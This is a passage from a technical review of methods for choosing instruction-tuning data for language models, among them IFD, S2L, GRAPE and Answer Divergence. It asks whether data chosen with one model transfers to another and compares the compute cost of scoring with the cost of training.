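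Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, which is too large to tell GPT-2 and GPT-Neo apart. But Llama 2's own scores gave the best result at every budget, and GPT-4 also preferred the resulting models in direct comparisons. The small model seems to keep perhaps half of the benefit over random choice. It took 8 minutes to score Alpaca, while Llama 2 took 161. However, the reward model used in MoDS took 1,400 minutes in the same comparison despite being much smaller than Llama 2, probably because of the software setup.

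In human comparisons on 100 prompts, the model trained on the 5% of Alpaca that GPT-2 selected had 50 wins, 18 ties and 32 losses against the model trained on all of Alpaca. With GPT-4's responses, the advantage almost disappeared, at 49 wins, 5 ties and 46 losses.

### Learning percentage: which examples take longest to learn?

IFD measures difficulty at one moment. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, measure how early in training a model learns an example. If P₀ is the perplexity before training, P₁ the perplexity after one pass through the data and Pₙ the perplexity at the end, then

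> learning percentage = (P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ − Pₙ)

Suppose the perplexity of one example falls from 10 to 4 in the first pass and ends at 2. Its learning percentage is 6/8, or 75%. If another example's perplexity falls from 10 to 8 in the first pass and also ends at 2, its learning percentage is 25%. The selector rates the second example as harder and gives it priority. To keep the subset varied, it clusters the pool by embedding and takes the examples with the lowest percentages in each cluster. A shorter version divides the first-pass drop by P₀ alone, so the small model needs only one pass of training.

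Mekala and colleagues used OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters to choose 10% of Alpaca for training OPT-13B. With each selector, the resulting model won more than half its comparisons against OPT-13B trained on all of Alpaca, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Selecting with the 350-million-parameter model gave a win rate an average of 1.4 points lower than selecting with OPT-13B itself. The standard error of a single win rate on these 805 prompts is about 1.8 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

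Mekala and colleagues measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of examples that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On Alpaca, the tau between a smaller model's ranking and OPT-13B's was 0.52 for the 350-million-parameter model, 0.61 for the 1.3-billion, 0.65 for the 2.7-billion and 0.69 for the 6.7-billion. A tau of 0.52 means the two rankings agree on 76% of pairs. As with Superfiltering, agreement was lower among the top-ranked examples, so they recommend a selector of at least 2.7 billion parameters when choosing only a few examples.

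Their comparisons with random choice are encouraging, but they don't test a small model choosing data for a larger one. When OPT and Llama 2 models selected 10% of the data for themselves, they beat models trained on a random 10% from the same clusters in 54% to 59% of comparisons. The experiments with a small selector and a larger target use full Alpaca or the AlpaGasus method as the baseline instead. Against AlpaGasus, OPT-6.7B won 50.25% of the time with data chosen by the 350-million-parameter model, which is a draw.

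The hardest examples are also more likely to be faulty. Mekala and colleagues read 250 examples from the hardest 1% of Alpaca and found six faulty ones, a rate of 2.4%, whereas a human clean-up of the whole dataset had removed 0.47%. Responses in the hardest 1% averaged 547 characters, twice the average for the pool, so the method shares IFD's length bias.

### S2L: sampling across ways of learning

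*SmallToLarge (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model on the pool and records its loss on each example at regular intervals. This list of losses is the example's trajectory. One example's loss might fall from 3.0 to 1.0 to 0.5, while another's stays near 3.0 throughout. S2L clusters examples with similar trajectories and draws equally from the clusters at random, without preferring hard examples.

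If a cluster has fewer examples than an equal share of the budget, S2L takes all of them and divides the remaining budget equally among the other clusters. With a budget of 90 and clusters of 10, 50 and 200, it takes 10, 40 and 40. Rare kinds of example therefore make up a larger share of the subset than of the pool.

The paper proves that examples with similar trajectories on the small model have similar gradients on the large one, but the proof assumes that each example's losses are close on both models. This is doubtful, since Li and colleagues found that perplexities differ greatly in scale between small and large models. The proof's bound also contains a term that stays positive even when the trajectories match exactly. A plot in the paper gives more direct support, showing that examples with similar trajectories on Pythia-70M also had similar trajectories on Pythia-2.8B, even where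 the two models' trends differed.

The main experiment used MathInstruct, a pool of 262,040 maths examples. S2L used Pythia-70M to choose 50,000 of them for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from a different family. Over six tests, Phi-2 averaged 57.3% with S2L's subset, 54.1% with a random one and 57.7% with the full pool. No other selector averaged more than about half a point above random choice. All runs had the same number of training steps, so the smaller subset saved no training time.

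In another experiment, training on half the pool for the usual three passes did halve the training time. Phi-3-mini averaged 65.4% with the half S2L chose and 65.2% with the full pool. Llama-2-7B averaged 48.2% with the half, down from 50.4% with the full pool, mostly because its score on simultaneous equations fell from 50.2% to 31.9%. S2L also beat random selection on summaries of radiology reports. Yang and colleagues tested S2L only on mathematics and radiology summaries, with target models of up to 7 billion parameters.

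### Why small and large models agree, and when they shouldn't

An example's difficulty depends partly on its text, such as how much of the response the instruction already contains. This is probably why IFD favours stories over sentence edits. Li and colleagues found this preference with both GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on Alpaca. For both models, "Write a story" was the most common request in the top 5% by IFD score, with 117 and 119 cases, and "Rewrite the sentence" was the most common in the bottom 5%. Li and colleagues also point out that language models learn similar expectations because they train on similar text.

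This helps explain the low overlap at small budgets. The two models tend to select the same kinds of request but often select different examples of each kind. If the benefit comes mainly from the mix of requests and the length of the responses, selecting data with GPT-2 can provide much of it. Judging more finely what a particular model still has to learn probably requires using that model to select the data.

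The method should fail on examples that are hard for the small model but easy for the large one. Suppose an example asks for 17 × 24 and the response is 408. A small model that can't multiply might give the response a perplexity of 8.0 without the question and 7.6 with it, an IFD of 0.95. A large model might go from 8.0 to 1.6, an IFD of 0.2. The small model would rank the example near the top, even though the large model can already produce the answer. A wider gap in ability should produce more such cases, which is consistent with the finding that agreement with OPT-13B falls as the smaller model shrinks. None of the published tests covered here, for any of the three methods, used a target model above 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current large models.

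S2L is less exposed to this problem, which may be why a 70-million-parameter model could choose useful maths data. It needs examples that behave alike in the small model to behave alike in the large one, even if the two models find different examples hard. S2L could still sample too few advanced problems if the small model learned nothing from a whole range of them. Their trajectories would all be flat, so S2L would put them in one cluster.

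### Graders trained once and reused

CaR's grader doesn't depend on the target model, so a developer can train it once and apply it to new pools. Recent work on models that handle images extends this idea.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SSR, a selector that scores each example from 0 to 5 on capabilities such as spatial reasoning and reading text in images, and labels its style, such as captioning or multiple choice. SSR then cycles through every combination of capability and style, taking the best remaining example for each until the budget runs out. A model trained on the 30% that SSR selected from a pool of 2.6 million examples kept 99.1% of full-data performance. A random 5% kept 89.3% in one of the comparisons, so a random 30% would presumably also come fairly close. Lyu and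 colleagues report that SSR beat random sampling at every budget and that, without retraining, its scoring models worked on new pools and its subsets worked on new target models.

*OnceSelect* (Dong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on reuse. It embeds each image and instruction with CLIP, a small model that represents pictures and text in the same space, and sorts one large pool into 128 clusters. A small classifier then trains on the most typical examples to predict their clusters, stopping before it becomes too accurate. The selector prefers examples on which the classifier has low confidence, and uses a sampling rule to avoid choosing similar ones together.

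The table shows how the target model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, performs when trained on 15% of each pool, as a percentage of its performance when trained on the whole pool. The classifier was trained only on the first pool.

| Pool | Random | OnceSelect |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-625K | 95.7 | 99.2 |
| Vision-Flan-186K | 98.8 | 103.4 |
| LRV-Sub-180K | 93.1 | 102.5 |

Selecting from either new pool took about 0.05 GPU hours. The margin over random choice was larger on the new pools than on the original one, which is good evidence that the classifier can be reused. Low confidence explains only part of the gain. When Dong and colleagues chose high-confidence examples instead, the first result fell to 97.4 but stayed above random, so much of the gain probably came from spreading the choices across clusters.

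These results apply only partly to text. Image pools contain many near-identical questions about similar pictures, and a selector can remove these without checking the answers. OnceSelect does not use the response, so on a text pool it would rate a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question as equally useful. SSR's division into capabilities and styles would be easier to adapt, since text examples also differ in both, but someone would have to define the categories and retest the scores.

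The evidence is mixed on whether a grader that scores only the text can be reused on new data. CaR's grader, trained on edits to Alpaca, selected 50,000 examples from a five-source mixture of 181,253, and Llama-2-7B performed better when trained on that selection than on the whole mixture. The same grader failed on a version of Alpaca with responses rewritten by GPT-4, even though it had been trained on the same instructions. A text grader may therefore work better on new topics than on responses of a different quality, so before reusing one it is safer to check that its scores still separate good examples from bad ones in the new pool.

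## Does data chosen with one model suit another?

Reusing a grader for new target models makes sense if an example's quality doesn't depend on which model trains on it. An accurate answer to a useful question would then help any model. AlpaGasus takes this approach, grading examples without reference to the target model. The opposing view is that the best data are those that fit the target model, because models differ in knowledge and writing style.

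Few studies have run the most direct test, in which two models each choose a subset and each model is then trained separately on both subsets. If the fit between data and model matters, each model should do best on the subset it chose, but if quality depends only on the example, it shouldn't matter which model chose.

### GRAPE: keep the response the target finds most probable

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, make the case for fit with a selector called GRAPE. Most selectors choose among instructions that each come with one response. GRAPE keeps all the instructions and chooses among several responses to each:

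1. Collect responses to the same instruction from existing datasets or from several models.
2. Run the untuned target model over each response and compute its probability given the instruction.
3. Keep the most probable response and fine-tune as usual.

For an instruction x with candidate responses y₁, …, y_J, the rule is

> keep the yⱼ for which P(yⱼ | x) is largest

Taken literally, this favours short responses, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A response of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability of 0.25, while a response of eight tokens with probability 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.17, even though the model predicts each token of the longer response better.

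The argument for the rule is that fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so responses the model would be unlikely to write may distort what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues measured how far training moved the weights. For Mistral-7B, the distance was 8.006 with the most probable responses and 8.029 with the least probable. This fits the argument, but a 0.3% difference is too small to explain much.

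The first GRAPE experiment used UltraInteract, a set of about 80,800 coding, maths and logic problems with over 280,000 responses. Six models, the largest being Llama-3.1-405B, wrote about ten times as many new responses, and a filter removed those with wrong answers. GRAPE then chose as many responses per problem as the original set had. The table gives averages over six coding and maths tests.

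| Target model | Original responses | Llama-3.1-405B's responses | Three times as many, at random | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Training on GRAPE's selection beat training on the strongest model's responses for all four target models. The largest gain over the original responses, 11.6 points for Qwen, is probably overstated. Qwen's two TheoremQA scores in the original-response row are identical to those of the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B, which looks like a copying error. Without that test, the gain is 7.4 points. The comparison also doesn't include a randomly chosen set of the same size.

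The second experiment has one. Zhang and colleagues combined the post-training data of two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, and found 350,400 instructions with at least two different responses, or 1.03 million pairs in all. The averages below cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and AlpacaEval.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable response | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
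| Random response | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| S2L | 350,400 | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| All responses | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| GRAPE | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

(The paper labels the first row "Highest", but it must be the least-probable baseline that the text describes, since GRAPE itself takes the highest.)

GRAPE beat random choice by 2.5 to 3.8 points and beat training on three times as much data. For two of the three target models, S2L chose from the same pairs using a smaller model's losses, and it did worse than random choice for both. GRAPE's gains came mostly from maths, coding and AlpacaEval. The average counts AlpacaEval twice, once with and once without length control. MMLU scores rose by at most 1.4 points.

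The rule also helped when all the candidates came from one model. Zhang and colleagues generated ten responses per instruction with Qwen2.5-72B and used Mistral-7B to choose among them. Mistral's length-controlled win rate was 28.1% after tuning on the chosen responses, against 25.8% with ordinary Qwen responses. The raw win rate rose much more, from 24.3% to 33.1%, so the tuned model was probably writing longer answers. A rule that favours short responses would not be expected to have this effect, so the selection may in practice have averaged over tokens.

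However, data that fits a model more closely does not always train it better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on solutions sampled from an already tuned copy of itself, which should fit it best of all. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 with this data, against 36.8 with the original UltraInteract responses. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety. GRAPE's rule therefore seems to work only for choosing among good responses from elsewhere.

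The experiments also don't test training one model on responses chosen with another, such as training Mistral on the responses to which Llama assigned the highest probability. If both models would assign the highest probability to mostly the same responses, GRAPE may simply be selecting clear, conventional writing that suits any model.

### The best response changes with the model and the length of training

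Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, retested GRAPE's rule against its opposite. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, answered the 12,000 problems of a maths dataset. Five Qwen student models were then each trained on the answers to which they assigned the highest probability and, separately, on those to which they assigned the lowest. The table shows the score from training on the most probable answers minus the score from training on the least probable, averaged over ten tests.

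| Student | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +8.5 | +7.8 |
| 3B | +10.9 | +6.6 |
| 4B | +9.1 | +2.5 |
| 7B | +7.6 | −1.0 |
| 8B | +4.0 | −1.5 |

After one pass over the data, as in Zhang and colleagues' training, GRAPE's rule works best for every student. After five passes, it is still clearly best for the small students but not for the two largest. Dang and colleagues suggest that improbable answers contain more new information, which a small model can't absorb and a larger one needs time to learn. The small students often ended up repeating the question or a line of working.

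The evidence that the advantage shrinks is convincing, but the evidence that it reverses is less convincing. The 7B student's deficit comes entirely from AIME, a 30-question competition test on which the two versions differ by three questions. Each figure is also from the best of up to 20 checkpoints, picked by test score. The students differ in more than size, since the 7B model had specialised in maths and the 8B model belongs to a newer generation. With only two teachers, the choice may also have been largely between Qwen's style and Gemma's.

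Other work supports choosing responses for a particular student. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had nine teacher models answer maths questions and kept only the questions that all nine got right. Students trained on the more accurate teachers' answers did not consistently do better, and correctness can't explain this because every answer used for training was correct.

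The selector SCAS uses the student's losses and internal states to estimate how large an update each correct answer would force on the student, without a backward pass. For each question, it draws an answer at random from the fifth with the smallest estimated updates. It then trains the student and scores the answers again with the updated student. With 30 teachers to choose from, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 52.4 over six tests with SCAS and 49.1 with the best rival, GRACE, which also takes the student into account.

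*The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) likewise uses the student's probabilities, but computes them for each reasoning step from only the nearby text. It chose one correct solution per problem from three teachers, and the resulting 817 examples were better training data than the best single teacher's solutions. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) instead selects a single teacher, the one whose opening tokens have the lowest average loss under the pretrained student.

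These results don't quite prove that different students need different responses. The strongest teacher isn't the best one, but a single ranking of teachers could still hold for every student. The retest by Dang and colleagues comes closest to showing a difference between students, because the same rule had very different effects on small and large ones.

### Answer Divergence: two models choose for each other

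Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, did run the exchange, for a selector that chooses among instructions. Their method, ADG, ignores the response in the pool and looks at how much the model's own answers to an instruction vary:

1. Sample five answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of tokens more random.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding by averaging the model's last four layers over the answer's tokens, and scale it to length 1.
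3. Compute how far apart the five embeddings are and in how many directions they spread.
4. Sort the instructions into 1,000 clusters by meaning, and take the highest-scoring ones from each cluster in proportion to its size.

With μ for the mean of the embeddings, the two measures in the third step are

> D = 1 − ‖μ‖²
>
> I = 1 − (variation along the main direction) / (total variation)

If all the answers agree, the mean also has length 1 and D is 0. The value of I is 0 when the answers differ along a single line and rises as they spread in more directions. (The paper calls I "anisotropy", although it is highest when the spread is most even.) The score is a weighted average of the two, and 0.6 × D + 0.4 × I worked best.

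For example, if the model gives three answers to an instruction and their embeddings are at right angles to one another, ‖μ‖² is 1/3, so D is 0.67. The variation is split equally between two directions, so I is 0.5 and the score is 0.60. If two of the embeddings for another instruction are identical and the third is at right angles to them, D is 0.44, I is 0 and the score is 0.27. ADG ranks the first instruction higher because the model gives three different kinds of answer to it. ADG is meant to find instructions on which the model is uncertain, though a vague instruction would also get varied answers.

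For the exchange, instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each selected 10,000 examples from the version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses. The scores are means over five training runs.

| Trained model | Chosen by | Average | Code | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 69.06 | 64.40 | 67.36 | 75.43 |
| Qwen2.5 | LLaMA3 | 68.63 | 62.69 | 67.11 | 76.09 |
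| Qwen2.5 | Random | 66.76 | 61.80 | 66.80 | 71.69 |
| LLaMA3 | LLaMA3 | 50.85 | 42.14 | 60.31 | 50.11 |
| LLaMA3 | Qwen2.5 | 50.19 | 41.11 | 59.61 | 49.84 |
| LLaMA3 | Random | 46.06 | 38.30 | 57.07 | 42.81 |

Each model did slightly better with data chosen using that model, by 0.43 points for Qwen and 0.66 for LLaMA3. Data chosen with the other model kept 81% of the gain over random selection for Qwen and 86% for LLaMA3. The loss was largest on code, at 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.0 for LLaMA3. Li and colleagues suggest that models differ more in how they structure and format programs, so one model's variation in code is a weaker guide to another's.

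ADG is far more sensitive to its settings than to the choice of model. With 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000, LLaMA3's average falls to about 46, no better than random selection. With seven sampled answers instead of five, the average is 46.8. The default settings gave the best average on these same benchmarks, so LLaMA3's gain over random on this pool may be inflated. ADG's scores still separate better data from worse, since the 10,000 lowest-scoring examples gave an average of only 37.9.

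The choices may transfer because the method changes the mix of tasks. Compared with the whole pool, the selected examples include more maths and more questions with a few definite options, and fewer writing tasks. Two models could produce that same shift while selecting many different examples. The test covers only one pool and two models of similar size, so it doesn't show what happens when a much weaker model selects the data.

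### Do subsets keep their ranking on a larger model?

In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared whole subsets across model sizes. They searched for a "recipe", a sequence of filtering, mixing and deduplication steps, by training a model on the subset each candidate produced. They ran the search with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a pool of 90,000 examples, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on seven of the subsets.

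| Subset | 1.5B score | 7B score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 51.92 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 51.90 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 51.76 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 50.33 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 49.22 |
| 6 | 25.74 | 44.54 |
| 7 | 25.90 | 39.47 |

The rank correlation is 0.82, but it depends heavily on the two worst subsets. Among the other five it is 0.6, far too weak to rely on with so few subsets. The third subset was almost six points behind the second on the small model and level with it on the large one. Results from the small model separated the bad subsets from the decent ones but didn't reliably rank the decent ones. Both models belong to the same family, which probably makes their rankings more similar.

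In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the best single selector differed between models. For Llama-3.2-1B it was random choice, for Qwen2.5-1.5B it was a filter for variety in the requested tasks, and for Qwen2.5-3B it was a method based on neuron activations. But all three ranked in the top four for every model, and the gaps between them were mostly about one point, so this is only weak evidence that the best selector depends on the model.

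### A ranking built from published results

*Take the essence and discard the dross* compares selectors across papers and checks two of them on a second target model. It describes each selector by its performance improvement ratio and its selected dataset fraction. The ratio is the score of the model trained on the selected data divided by the score of the model trained on the full pool. The fraction is the share of the pool that the selector keeps. The review plots one against the other, draws a line through InstructMining and InstructionGPT-4, and measures each selector's efficiency by its distance above or below that line.

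It ranks feasibility separately. A selector scores well if it trains few models, has few steps and public code, doesn't need retraining for a new model or pool, and doesn't need a commercial model. The table gives the ratios and the feasibility ranks, where 1 is best. SHED, which the other sections don't cover, fine-tunes a model 500 times to estimate what each cluster of examples contributes.

| Selector | Improvement ratio | Feasibility rank |
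|---|---|---|
| IFD | 1.747 | 4 |
| SelectIT | 1.653 (inferred) | 1 |
| Nuggets | 1.519 | 1 |
| LESS | 1.491 (inferred) | 5 |
| Superfiltering | 1.475 | 3 |
| SHED | 1.460 (inferred) | 8 |
| InstructionGPT-4 | 1.443 | 6 |
| DEITA | 1.426 | 7 |
| InstructMining | 1.400 (inferred) | 7 |
| InsTag | 1.344 | 2 |
| CaR | 1.343 | 1 |
| AlpaGasus | 1.284 | 1 |

When the ranking also accounts for the fraction of data selected, IFD is the most efficient, followed by LESS, Superfiltering, Nuggets, InsTag, DEITA and AlpaGasus. The table only loosely supports the trade-off the review describes between efficiency and feasibility, since two of the three selectors with the highest ratios tie for first in feasibility. MoDS had a ratio of 3.34 with 2% of the data, but the review left it out of the ranking on the grounds that it in effect selects twice.

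The ratios are also less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Four of the twelve come from a regression, because the original papers had not compared the tuned models directly in the required setting. Three of those four lie within 0.001 of a straight line through two selectors, AlpaGasus and Superfiltering. The baseline runs through one inferred value and one from a model that handles images. Feasibility ranks can also be wrong. For example, the review counts Superfiltering as training GPT-2, although the method uses GPT-2 without further training.

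The review also tested IFD and AlpaGasus with LLaMA-3-8B as the target model in place of Llama-2-7B. IFD's ratio fell from 1.747 to 1.512, while AlpaGasus's barely changed, from 1.284 to 1.287. The review attributes this stability to AlpaGasus grading examples without using the target model. That is plausible, but a comparison of two selectors on the 80 questions of MT-Bench can't establish it. IFD still scored well above AlpaGasus on the new target, so a selector that depends on the model can still be the better choice.

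IFD's lead doesn't hold everywhere. Wu and colleagues found it was the worst single selector for both Qwen models, because their scores on school maths collapsed. Qwen2.5-3B scored 21.2 on school maths with IFD and 64.6 with random selection. But Li and colleagues found that IFD beat random selection by nearly three points when selecting data for LLaMA3 from Alpaca with GPT-4's responses. The data pool and the tests seem to matter at least as much as the target model.

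### Choosing instructions and choosing responses

Both positions may be partly right, if one applies to choosing instructions and the other to choosing responses. The value of an instruction depends largely on what the finished model has to do and which tasks the pool neglects, and neither changes much from one target model to another. Correct responses to the same instruction differ mainly in wording, format and how much reasoning they spell out. Models differ in which of these responses is closest to what they would generate themselves, so the choice of response should depend more on the target model.

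The evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that selected instructions transfer between models better than selected responses. Exchanging selected instructions between LLaMA3 and Qwen lost less than a fifth of the gain over random selection, whereas probable answers helped small student models much more than large ones. However, the first result concerns two similar models and the second a range of sizes, so the contrast may come from how much the models differ rather than from what was selected. Superfiltering also suggests this, because replacing Llama 2 with the much smaller GPT-2 seems to have lost about half the benefit even though the method selects instructions.

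Settling the question would require training models of similar size on responses selected with one another. GRAPE's second experiment already provides most of what is needed, because it used each of three such models to select from the same 1.03 million pairs. Training each model on the data selected with the other two would take six more fine-tuning runs.

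## What does selection cost, and when does it repay the cost?

A selector that tailors its choices to one target model has to score the pool again for each new model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute scoring takes compared with training. Two rules of thumb give a fair estimate of both.

### Counting operations

A forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6N per token. (LoRA needs somewhat fewer, since it skips the gradients of the frozen weights.)

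Suppose a pool holds a million examples of 500 tokens each, and the target model has 7 billion parameters. An epoch is one training pass through the data.

> perplexity of every example: 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 7 × 10¹⁸ operations
>
> one epoch on the whole pool: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹
>
> one epoch on a chosen tenth: 2.1 × 10¹⁸

Scoring by perplexity takes more than three times as much compute as training on the chosen tenth, because the selector has to process a million examples to find the best 100,000. Gradient scoring needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass, so it takes about as much compute as training for one epoch on all million examples.

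The table adds each scoring cost to the cost of training on 100,000 examples. The last column shows how many randomly chosen examples one could train on for the same total.

| Selection method | Scoring | Scoring and training | Random examples for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 100,000 |
| Embeddings from a 220M model | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 110,000 |
| Perplexity from a 0.7B model | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 133,000 |
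| Gradients from a 0.7B model | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 |
| Perplexity from the 7B model | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 9.1 × 10¹⁸ | 433,000 |
| Gradients from the 7B model | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | The whole pool, with 10% to spare |

If the 7B model computes the perplexities, selection is worthwhile only if the 100,000 selected examples produce a better model than 433,000 random ones would. With a scoring model a tenth of the size, they only have to produce a better model than 133,000 random ones would. But the smaller model may select worse examples, as GPT-2 did when it replaced Llama 2 in Superfiltering.

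Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, separate two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Giving every method the same amount of training shows which data are better. Giving every method the same total, with scoring included, shows whether to run the selector at all. They also give a simple test for saving compute. If α is the share of a full run's training that remains after selection, and ρ is the cost of selection divided by the cost of that full run, selection saves compute when

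> ρ < 1 − α

In the example, α is 0.1. Perplexity from the 7B model has ρ = 0.33 and passes. Gradients have ρ = 1 and fail for any α. A random subset also passes, so a selector that passes may still not be worth using.

Many published selectors need more than one pass. *MADS* (2026), which presents a selector without a warm-up stage, counts two forward passes per example for IFD and one per anchor task for Nuggets. If the anchors also averaged 500 tokens, Nuggets with 1,000 anchors would need about 1.4 × 10²² operations on the million examples, or nearly 700 full epochs. Yin and Rush put LESS, with its warm-up and four checkpoints, at 8.27 × 10¹⁸ operations on a pool of 95.7 million tokens, about 1.8 epochs of training on that pool.

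The LESS estimate is based on timings of 6 hours for the warm-up and 48 hours for the gradients on one A100 GPU. At the speed these timings imply, perplexity scoring in the example would take about 46 hours, training on the chosen tenth would take about 14 hours, and training for the full epoch would take about 137 hours. LESS also stored 17.7 GB of shortened gradients for about 270,000 examples, so a million examples would need about 65 GB.

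Timings depend on the set-up as well as the method. *TRIM* (2025) reports preparation times of 27.96 hours for S2L and 1.41 hours for the other selectors on a newer H200 GPU. But S2L has to train its scoring model on the whole pool, and *TRIM* used a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas S2L's developers had used one with 70 million.

Counting only training compute can greatly understate how much compute a selector uses. GRAPE achieved a better average score than the Tulu 3 model after training on 350,400 examples for one epoch, compared with 939,000 for two. Zhang and colleagues describe this as roughly a sixth of the training compute. However, GRAPE also ran a forward pass over 1.03 million responses, which takes as much compute as training on about 343,000. If the examples were of similar length, GRAPE's total compute was about 37% of Tulu 3's, which is still a large saving.

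### One budget for scoring and training

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, by Yin and Rush, is the most thorough test of selectors on a shared budget. It changes the usual selection problem by limiting operations instead of examples. Write D for the pool, S for the subset, V for the query set, T(S) for the model trained on S, and P for its performance. The task is to find

> the S ⊆ D for which P(V; T(S)) is largest, subject to C_T(S) + Σ_{x ∈ D} C_v(x) ≤ K

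C_T(S) is the compute needed to train on the subset, C_v(x) is the compute needed to score one example, and K is the compute budget. The sum runs over the whole pool, so choosing a smaller subset reduces the training compute but not the scoring compute.

Yin and Rush compared random selection with four classes of selector. The costs are for their data pool, with a 7B model computing the perplexities and gradients.

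| Class | How it scores an example | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon (BM25) | Word overlap with the query set | 1 × 10⁸ |
| Embedding | Cosine similarity to the query set, using a 220M encoder | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Perplexity | Perplexity under a model tuned on the query set | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gradient (LESS) | Similarity of its gradient to the query set's | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ |

They model performance after training on k examples with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

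> P(k) = P₀ + (P̄ − P₀) × (1 − e^(−λ C(k) / C(|D|)))

P₀ is the untuned model's score, and P̄ is the ceiling, which the paper assumes every method reaches after an epoch on the whole pool. C(|D|) is the compute used in that epoch. The parameter λ measures how quickly performance rises with compute, so a better selector has a higher λ. The paper defines C(k) as the compute used for both training and scoring. This would make performance rise during scoring, before any training, so it makes more sense to count only training compute in the exponent and subtract scoring compute from the budget.

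For a simulation, Yin and Rush set λ to 5 for random choice, 10 for BM25, 40 for perplexity and 80 for gradients. Applying these invented values to the million examples shows why the size of the scoring model matters. Suppose the budget is 43% of a full epoch. Random choice and BM25 can use all of it for training, and achieve 89% and 99% of the possible gain. Perplexity from the 7B model leaves enough to train on a tenth of the pool, which achieves 98%. If a 0.7B model gave equally good scores, perplexity would achieve the same 98% with a budget of only 13%. With that budget, random choice would achieve 49% and BM25 74%.

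For the real experiments, they trained over 600 models on between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. The target models were Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 8 billion. The tests were MMLU, BBH and IFEval. They used five random seeds for each of the smallest subsets and three for each of the others.

When only training was counted, LESS gave the best results and perplexity came second. When scoring was counted as well, BM25 and embeddings did better than both for the 7B and 8B targets. They generally remained the better choice at 13B, although perplexity came close on larger subsets. Perplexity and LESS did better only for the 70B target, still with a 7B scoring model, and only on subsets of more than 5% of the pool.

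Yin and Rush extended the curves fitted to the smaller models and estimated that selecting data by perplexity is worth the compute it uses when the target model is about 5 times larger than the scoring model, and selecting by gradients when it is about 10 times larger. The 70B runs support the estimate for gradients. No run used a target near 35B, so the estimate for perplexity relies on extrapolation from the 7B and 13B runs.

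A forward pass over the pool with a scoring model one-fifth the target's size takes about 7% (1/15) of the compute needed to train the target for one epoch on the same pool. LESS takes as much compute as 1.8 epochs when its scoring model is the same size as the target, and 18% of an epoch when the target is 10 times larger.

### How far the ratios generalise

All these runs trained for a single epoch. A selector scores the pool only once, so training for more epochs reduces the compute spent on selection relative to training. In the example, scoring perplexity with the 7B model takes 33% of the compute of a full one-epoch run, but only 11% of a three-epoch run. The break-even ratios might therefore be lower with more epochs, although repeated passes over the same data gradually bring less benefit.

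The pool was also modest. A larger pool doesn't change the ratios if the subset grows in proportion, but many developers want a fixed number of examples. Using perplexity to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of a million would take 33 times as much compute as training on them. Subset size can determine whether selection is worthwhile even for similarity search on a model's internal states. Luo and colleagues report that this method justifies its extra compute over random choice only when it selects about 326,000 examples or more.

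Each run had a single target task with a query set of 50 to 285 examples. This suits BM25 and embeddings, which select data that resembles the query set. Someone building a general assistant may have no such set. The results therefore favour these two methods for a narrow task, but they give little evidence about which method needs the least compute to choose broadly useful data.

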